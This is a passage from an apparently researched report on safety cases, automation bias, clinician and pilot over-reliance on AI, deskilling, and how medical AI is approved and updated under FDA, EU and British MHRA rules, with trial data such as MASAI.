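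So far, they have built only the part for use during design. They model a nuclear inspection robot mathematically, and when the results from one verification tool change, their software rewrites the corresponding GSN argument. Engineers still have to link the results from a second tool by hand. The plan for the later stages includes reopening a claim when its confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. The score draws on the kinds of calculation that Graydon and Holloway criticised, so an alarm based on a measured failure rate would be easier to defend.

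### Keeping people's understanding

Bloomfield (2026) argued in *Understanding* that producing safety cases faster could defeat their purpose. The people who approve a system must understand its risks well enough to take responsibility for them. If software writes a fluent, consistent case, they may think they understand it until someone asks them to explain a step. Companies have already begun using AI to draft nuclear licensing documents.

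Bloomfield has worked on a tool that assembles cases from reusable pieces of reasoning called "theories". Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the theories are sound instead of checking every connection. But Bloomfield warns that checking a theory may be as hard as reading the whole case, and that reviewers who receive a finished argument may discuss and challenge it less. Another concern is that a language model may make plausible mistakes that reviewers overlook.

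Bloomfield proposes that each decision-maker state in writing what they understand, what they doubt and why their understanding is sufficient. Organisations could test that understanding by giving reviewers a generated case with a planted flaw, or by asking them to defend a case without the software's help. Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary, and the evidence it cites that AI tools can erode understanding comes from programming rather than safety assessment.

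The planted-flaw test could also settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could give one group of reviewers cases written by people and another group generated cases, hide the same flaws in both sets, and compare how many each group finds. Until someone does this, the hospital has good reason to automate the bookkeeping, such as updating test figures and reopening affected claims, but to have people write and defend the reasoning.

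## What users expect of the system and how far they rely on it

Every safety case includes assumptions about people. The hospital assumes that radiologists will read the images its program doesn't flag as carefully as they did before. The airline assumes that pilots will notice when the diversion program recommends an unsuitable airport, and the nuclear operator assumes that control-room staff will check the program's diagnosis against their own instruments. A false assumption about people is a design fault, just as a wrong formula would be. Bloomfield and Rushby note that system failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, so that analysts overlook the wider setting in which people use it. Their examples include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

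### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In both crashes, the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), examined how Boeing had assessed this danger. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The rating relied on assumptions about the crew:

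- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately adjust the trim to relieve the extra force on the control column.
- They would follow the procedure they had memorised, which includes switching off the electric trim.

Boeing had pilots try this in a simulator, where engineers moved the tail surface as MCAS would. They did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement. On the real flights, the sensor's bad reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

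Three crews faced the problem and responded differently. The first, on a Lion Air flight, countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the electric trim, and they landed safely. The next crew to fly that aircraft countered more than 20 movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few, and crashed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently did switch off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The switches were apparently back on shortly before it crashed, when MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two accidents killed 346 people.

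Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and the company used them for all its aircraft models, so checking the assessment against the guidance would not have exposed the fault. To find it, someone had to test how ordinary crews responded to the whole failure, with all its alarms.

### The arithmetic of a human checker

Suppose the X-ray program is wrong about 5% of images. A radiologist checks every answer, accepts 60% of the wrong ones and overrides 2% of the right ones. If overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, the share of images that the two get wrong together is

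0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.049, or 4.9%.

The program alone would have been wrong about 5%, so the radiologist's work has hardly changed the total. Other figures give different results:

| Program's error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers overridden | Error rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 2.6% |

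In the last row, the program has improved and the radiologist behaves as before, so the pair makes 2.6 times as many mistakes as the program would alone. The radiologist still catches 40% of the program's mistakes, so the higher total does not mean the hospital should remove the radiologist. Overriding a correct "no tumour" may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but accepting a wrong one may leave a cancer untreated.

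These figures also matter for the safety case. If the hospital claims that radiologists catch 90% of wrong answers but they actually catch 40%, wrong answers will go uncaught on 3% of images instead of 0.5%, which is six times as often.

Measuring reliance requires knowing how often users accept the system's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists, among other signs of excessive reliance, accepting a larger share of answers than the system gets right. By this test, a radiologist who accepts 95% of the answers from a program that is 95% accurate is relying on it appropriately. But if the radiologist accepts right and wrong answers alike at that rate, the two together will be wrong 9.5% of the time.

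### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output or to overlook something because the system did not flag it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied whether radiologists accept wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the experiment in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

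| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The study compared right advice with wrong advice, so the gap includes any benefit of the right advice. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and few products in use are wrong as often as 12 times in 40.

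In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI. According to Sánchez, readers working alone found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed, but only 39% when they had its prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time when they had the AI.

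This result casts doubt on the safeguard of having a radiologist read every image and using the X-ray program only to suggest extra findings. That safeguard works only if radiologists read as carefully as they did before they had the program. The readers in this test were less careful, though the test was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors.

People follow wrong advice from humans as well as from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

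A reader and an AI can still do well together if the AI's correct flags help the reader find more cancers than its errors cause the reader to miss. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, also included in Sánchez's review, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which readers might have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76). The trial measured the readers and the AI together on real patients, which is much stronger evidence for a safety case than the AI's accuracy alone, but it covered only one AI system in one country's screening programme.

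### Language models and the rejection of good advice

Wrong advice from language models also misleads doctors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers put serious errors into some of the suggestions (three of the six, according to Sánchez). About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, and the group with flawed suggestions reasoned significantly less well.

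Doctors can also gain too little from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and others may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial tested neither explanation.

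Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies of the subject have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. The same article cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. Either under-reliance or over-reliance could produce that result, and a hospital needs to know which problem it has because the remedies are opposite.

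Doctors do not always adopt what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients, some of whom talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes that specialists wrote for these patients and for the others. This is evidence that the specialists did not simply copy the chatbot's output, but it does not show how they would have handled a serious error.

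### Pilots and reactor operators

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a program almost identical to the airline's. Thirty-two professional pilots flew three simulated emergencies with one of four versions of a diversion assistant. Two versions recommended airports. A third made no recommendations but helped pilots assess nearby airports throughout the flight, and the fourth did neither.

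In the last emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other aircraft that would also divert there. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover filled up. Fourteen of the 32 pilots chose Hanover, and the number ranged from one to six across the groups of eight. Some of these pilots had seen no recommendation, so over-reliance cannot explain every case. But recommendations did influence which airports the pilots considered. Of the 16 pilots who received them, 11 considered the first few airports on their list, which were the AI's choices. Only two of the other 16 considered the first few on theirs, which were the nearest airports.

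People can agree with an AI without over-relying on it. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which the AI favoured, and nearly all of those without AI support chose it too. A study without that comparison group might have counted the pilots' agreement with the AI as automation bias.

Researchers have also put AI assistants in real aircraft with test pilots, but Stanford University (2026) reported in January that they were still analysing the results.

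The case that reactor operators would rely too heavily on AI rests largely on analogy. The wiki page *automation bias* describes how operators might stop watching for problems because no alert has appeared, or follow an AI's advice even when their other instruments contradict it. It adds that a language model may reinforce an operator's mistaken assessment by agreeing with it. These dangers are plausible, but the percentages from mammography do not apply to a control room, where several people follow written procedures together. Nuclear operators already train staff in full-scale simulators, so they could measure the effect by giving crews a realistic plant fault and a wrong diagnosis from the AI.

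### Loss of skill

A human checker also needs the skill to do the task without the AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Once introduced, the AI was automatically on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

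The AI may not have caused the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, which suggests the doctors mainly found fewer of the less dangerous growths. They may also have kept their skill but paid less attention. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that constant use of such tools can make clinicians less motivated and less focused.

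Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
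| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant gain or loss in either group once the AI was gone.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI exposure were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval was 0.76 to 1.12. A moderate drop in detection, to around 0.8 times the earlier odds, would fit both results, although the studies counted different growths and used different AI products.

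Pilots had this problem long before AI. Inside Science describes an older simulator study in which 16 pilots faced simple instrument failures. They usually noticed that something was wrong but were poor at working out what, and the researchers recommended more practice. Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as 'autopilot' risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026) reports that doctors and Lufthansa safety experts have similarly proposed requiring clinicians to do a minimum amount of work without AI, much as pilots must show they can still fly manually.

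### Where wrong expectations come from

Hospitals often first learn about a product from the company that sells it. Epic, for instance, reported much better performance for its first sepsis model than outside researchers found. Sánchez notes that clinicians could not easily notice the model's weaknesses because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

A high benchmark score can mislead even when it is accurate. GPT-4's score of 92% in the trial by Goh and colleagues would have poorly predicted how well doctors did with its help. An average also hides the cases a system handles badly. A brochure could truthfully call the contouring network in the earlier example 99.94% accurate, which would be dangerously reassuring to a clinician treating a patient with altered anatomy.

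Early experience is also a poor guide to a program's reliability. The first cases may be easy, and even if they aren't, a program that is wrong in 5% of cases has a 60% chance of getting its first ten right (0.95¹⁰). One that is wrong in 20% still has an 11% chance. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues began with an emergency in which the assistant gave good advice. New users of a real product may see much the same sequence by chance.

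Fluent answers may increase automation bias, because a language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no direct test. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a related experiment in which general users trusted wrong answers from an AI. With AI advice available, their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, and paying people for correct answers hardly helped.

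### How well the remedies work

**Labels and warnings.** A model card is a developer's short description of a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. None of these experiments tested a model card by itself, but the study of pilots included a similar warning. The researchers told every pilot that the AI ignored anything not shown in its table, which did not include traffic, yet many pilots still chose Hanover. A warning at the moment of decision, such as "traffic at Hanover not checked", might work better than a general one beforehand, but the study did not test this.

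In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users who saw the AI's confidence level became better at following the AI when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. Showing users the AI's past performance made them follow it more, even when it was wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested confidence signals with 72 doctors. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating generated by three language models of different families and shown with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

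This is one of the better results for any remedy, although the trial cannot show which part of the display helped. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and these may be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes models naturally share. If all the models misread a case in the same way, the light could be green for a wrong answer, and the doctor would have even more reason to accept it.

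**Explanations.** Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with GPT-4's answers in one of three forms:

| Form of the answer | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses they adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
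| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (may be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (may be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists to find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. Part of their advantage came from better advice. In the cases that GPT-4 got right in every form or wrong in every form, the step-by-step version had no significant benefit, although it still did better after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. The result for ranked lists is more worrying, since doctors commonly use such lists to keep an open mind.

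The 44 doctors in the trial with flawed ChatGPT suggestions had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and the errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also receive training. Choosing naturally sceptical staff is unlikely to replace training. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI.

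A hospital could hide the program's answer until the radiologist has recorded their own. The closest evidence for this approach comes from the pilots who could use the assistant to plan during normal flight. In the medical emergency, six of the eight pilots who had both planning support and recommendations used the AI's advice to confirm their own plan, compared with two of the eight who had only recommendations. Planning support changed how the pilots reasoned, but nearly all of them chose the same airport with or without it, so the result does not show that planning first prevents bad decisions. In the Hamburg scenario, the pilots' plans were of little use because they had prepared for a more urgent emergency.

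Deciding first also takes time, and people who have committed to an answer may reject good advice. The clearest advantage of deciding first is that it leaves a record, so the hospital can count how often radiologists change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the program's output, and how often they change a wrong answer to a right one.

### What patients and the public expect

*Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussions in 14 medical communities on Reddit between January 2020 and March 2026. It found 6,514 posts about security, privacy or trust in healthcare AI. Human oversight came up in 31.6% of these posts and clinical safety in about 29%. Only 8.6% concerned explanations of AI decisions, and 1.7% concerned personally identifiable information. Some people were willing to accept AI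 if it had stronger safeguards, including human oversight.

Clinicians and students also write in these communities, and people without a strong opinion may not post at all, so the posts are not a survey of patients. The percentages measure what people discussed, not how many patients would accept AI or what error rate they would tolerate. Nayan and colleagues also cite 15 focus groups in which patients raised concerns about safety, choice and data security, but these have the same limitation.

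Still, many people in these discussions clearly want a clinician to remain responsible. A hospital that tells patients "a doctor checks every result" will probably reassure them. If its doctors accept 60% of the program's mistakes, patients are likely to think the check is much more effective than it is. The hospital could avoid this by measuring how many mistakes its doctors catch and publishing the figure. Aviation regulators, who grade AI partly by how much of a decision it leaves to a person, need the same kind of measurement to know how much the person's involvement helps.

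### Reliance over years of use

Most of these experiments covered at most a few dozen cases, and the AI was wrong far more often than a good product would be. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main test wrong, and the ChatGPT trials included errors in half of the cases. The experiments may understate automation bias, because people may check less carefully when errors are rare, or overstate it, because rare errors may stand out more.

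Answering the question by observing ordinary use would be slow. If the X-ray program is wrong once in 1,000 images and a radiologist reads 100 a day, they will see a wrong answer about once every ten working days. Collecting 100 wrong answers would take around four years, by which time the hospital may have replaced the program. The studies of lost skill are also short compared with a career. The Polish study covered three months of AI use, and each Norwegian doctor used AI for between 69 and 312 examinations.

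A hospital could get an earlier answer by running a test session with archived images and attaching wrong AI outputs to some of them. With 100 wrong outputs, it could estimate the share radiologists accept, to within about ten percentage points. Radiologists who know it is a test may be more careful than usual, so the share they accept in routine work could be higher. But if the hospital repeated the session every year and included some images without AI outputs, it could see whether radiologists were accepting more wrong outputs and whether their unaided skill was falling.

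## Getting medical AI approved and keeping it approved

The maker of the X-ray program needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell the program to American hospitals. The FDA reviews AI through the same three routes as other medical devices. The route depends on how risky the device is and whether something similar is already on sale.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | AI devices |
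|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to that one | 1,553 |
| De Novo | The risk is low to moderate and nothing similar is on sale | The device is safe and effective in its own right | 40 |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | The device is safe and effective, usually with clinical evidence | 21 |

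The FDA's list of AI-based medical devices had 1,614 entries as of September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

### One device through the American system

If the program only reorders the radiologists' queue, its maker would probably apply for 510(k) clearance. The maker must name a "predicate", an earlier device to compare the program with. One candidate is Rayvolve PTX-PE, a program for detecting collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, which the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page lists as cleared in March 2025.

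According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the new program must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker could support its case by running the program on stored X-rays and comparing its answers with radiologists' diagnoses. The FDA usually decides within 90 review days, although AI devices cleared in 2025 took a median of 142 days from submission to clearance.

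If the maker wanted the program to report normal X-rays without a radiologist, the intended use would change and the maker could no longer use this predicate. Without another predicate, the maker would have to use the De Novo route, for which the FDA's target is 150 review days. A device authorized through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later 510(k) submissions. Premarket approval is rare for AI, but PAPNET, a system for rechecking cervical smears that is usually cited as the first AI device the FDA authorized, took that route in 1995.

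A chain of comparisons can hide weak evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, point out that many predicates had little clinical testing, so the lack of evidence carries over from one device to the next. Small losses of accuracy could build up in the same way. If the first program finds 95% of collapsed lungs, and reviewers allow each successor to find up to 2 percentage points fewer than its predicate, the fourth successor could find only 87% even though every program in the chain passed its comparison.

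### Updating a model within agreed limits

Clearance applies to the version that the FDA reviewed. Since retraining can change a network's behaviour on every image, a significant update normally requires a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain updates authorised in advance. The FDA first finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024) and issued the current version in August 2025 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

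According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely impact. In a hypothetical plan for the X-ray program, the intended change is to retrain the network twice a year on images from more hospitals so that it misses fewer collapsed lungs in adults.

The method specifies where the new images come from, who labels them and how the maker keeps the test images separate. It also sets the results a new version must achieve. In a fresh test set with 1,000 collapsed lungs, the new version may miss no more than 10, including no more than 4 of the 200 from portable scanners. The maker must tell hospitals about each update and be able to restore the old version. The impact assessment weighs the expected benefit against new risks, such as extra false alarms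 that slow the queue.

Suppose the current version misses 9 of the 1,000, including 2 from portable scanners, and the retrained version misses 7, including 6 from portable scanners. The retrained version is better on average but does not meet the limit for portable scanners, so the maker cannot release it under the plan.

The maker may retrain the network and try again with new test images, but the plan should limit the number of attempts. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will pass.

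Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that some changes still require a new submission. For example, the X-ray program would need one before it could report images without a radiologist, because that would change what the device is for. Nor could a plan rely on an open-ended promise to "improve the model", since reviewers could not assess it in advance. A plan also does not address drift, such as a change in a hospital's scanners or patients.

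Few makers have used these plans so far. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, about 10%, had one.

### How much clinical testing devices have had

Studies of the FDA's records give very different figures for clinical testing because they count different things. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices, or 56%. There was none for 218, and the records for 180 did not show whether one had been done.

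The figures are much lower for studies that follow new patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by 2023, whose public summaries mentioned randomised trials for only 6 and prospective data for 53. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials of 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 and found them for 34. Most of these trials measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar. Only three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities.

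The last figure probably exaggerates the problem. Abulibdeh and colleagues identified trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials run by outside researchers. The FDA's list also includes whole MRI scanners and ultrasound machines that use AI to process images, and few people would demand a survival trial for each of those. The FDA says its public summaries leave out most of what makers may submit. Regulators may therefore have seen more evidence, but a hospital choosing between two products usually can't see it.

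### What recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, making 182 recalls in total. Of these, 109 concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, partly because many of the devices were too new to have had a later recall. However, an analysis that allowed for this also found more recalls early on. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and roughly another 3% had their first recall during the next two years.

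Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their raw figures, with recalls for 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The evidence was weaker after they adjusted for other characteristics. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

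Products that combined software and hardware had about 4.5 times the recall rate of software alone, so some of these recalls may have had little to do with AI. Problems with how people used a device were also associated with more recalls, although that estimate was uncertain too.

Lee and colleagues found that companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But listed companies may also sell more copies, which would give faults more chances to appear. Neither study measured how much hospitals used each device, so neither can separate these explanations. A program that misses cancers may also never be recalled, because nobody notices the missed cases.

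### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, provides much stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

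In the AI group, the program gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the number of "interval cancers", which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below 1.20, so AI passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

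Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and this difference was unlikely to be due to chance. In both groups, 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm (a specificity of 98.5%).

The trial had to be large because interval cancers are rare. A trial a tenth of the size would have had only eight or nine interval cancers in each group. Even comparing the number of cancers found at screening required many women. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, described by Sánchez, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they did not, but the difference still narrowly missed statistical significance.

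MASAI did not measure deaths, and it tested one version of one product, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with the newer version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so under MASAI's rule it would send more of these cancers to two radiologists. Both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but nobody has tested it in a trial like MASAI, and running a trial of 100,000 women for every update would not be feasible. A change control plan could set limits for such comparisons, but someone would still have to justify inferring better outcomes from better scores.

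### Two sets of rules in Europe

In the European Union, the maker of the X-ray program must comply with the Medical Device Regulation. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess most software that informs diagnosis before it goes on sale. Because the program needs this assessment, it also counts as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which imposes further duties.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act names automation bias as something the people overseeing it should know about. It also lets makers describe future changes at the first assessment and then introduce them without a new assessment, much like an American change control plan.

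These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, the date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready.

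Systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply must meet them only if their design later changes significantly. This spares makers from redoing old work, but it could also discourage useful updates. A company that launched the X-ray program in July 2028 might not fix a known weakness because the fix would bring the program under the new rules.

### The AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and regulators try out existing rules on difficult products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the pilot, in which one company tested a language model that looks up answers in official clinical guidelines. This model invented nothing in 436 medical answers, while a model without the safeguard invented information 23 times. If the questions were a random sample of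 those that doctors ask, the true rate is probably no higher than about one invention in 145 answers. This is a useful result, but at that rate a busy service could still produce several inventions a day.

In another pilot project, researchers monitored an AI product at two hospitals and found that staff at one were relying on it too heavily. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and inexperience contributed to this overreliance, which testing the model alone could not have revealed.

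The second phase involved seven products and ended in 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a change control plan for Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that writes hospital discharge summaries. The plan covers changes to the instructions given to the model, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring settings. Each kind of change has its own triggers and evidence requirements, and a person must approve every change. The team monitors the tool and tests updates using the same measures, including the rate of invented statements and the completeness of the summaries. The plan blocks any new version that misses a threshold.

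The size of a technical change was a poor guide to its importance. DeepX AI, for example, helps to sort skin lesions by urgency. If clinicians stopped confirming some of its answers, the model could stay the same and the rest of the software would hardly change, but the system would lose one of its main safeguards.

Another product, Octopath, shows how hard it can be to choose the right comparison. It detected 32% more dividing cells in tissue samples than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra detections were real. An evaluation that treated the pathologists' counts as correct would have recorded these as false alarms.

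Draft British regulations published in 2026 contain formal rules for change control plans, but only for devices that an independent "approved body" has to assess. This excludes the lowest-risk devices and most laboratory tests. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page announced a new strand of the programme, on mental health, on 23 November 2026.

### Generative and general-purpose models

Medical device rules depend largely on what the maker intends the product to do. A general-purpose language model has no single intended use, and its developer might not claim any medical purpose.

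According to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model by September 2026. IntuitionLabs reports that in 2026 the agency cleared an Aidoc product that uses a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks. The product has a defined task, identifying which scans are urgent, so the main obstacle to authorisation seems to be open-ended use rather than the size of the model. The FDA says it will look for ways to mark devices on its list that contain foundation models, so that clinicians and patients can recognise them.

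Some medical software needs no authorisation at all. Under an American law of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

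The X-ray program fails the first condition, and a chatbot for patients fails the third. A chatbot that advises doctors from written notes might meet all four. The FDA previously treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. In January 2026 it relaxed this interpretation, and it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

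The exemption relies on the doctor to catch mistakes. But a fluent explanation may satisfy the condition about independent review without helping the doctor notice a wrong answer, as the trial by Spitzer and colleagues suggests.

Products can also start performing medical functions without their makers intending it. The Airlock tested TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes. About 39% of real notes contained signs of output beyond the product's intended purpose when its safeguards were inactive, compared with 20% when they were active. One safeguard worked well in laboratory tests, where testers tried to manipulate the model, but had no significant effect in real use because doctors weren't trying to manipulate it. The improvement presumably came from another safeguard, which removes invented content.

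The wording of an answer also matters. "Your haemoglobin is low" reports a test result and "you appear to have iron deficiency anaemia" is close to a diagnosis, though both may lead a patient to do the same thing. Participants in an Airlock workshop gave weight to disclaimers when they discussed products in general terms, but paid much more attention to what each product did when they saw specific ones. What a product does seems a better basis for regulation than its disclaimer, since a disclaimer does not stop a model from giving a diagnosis.

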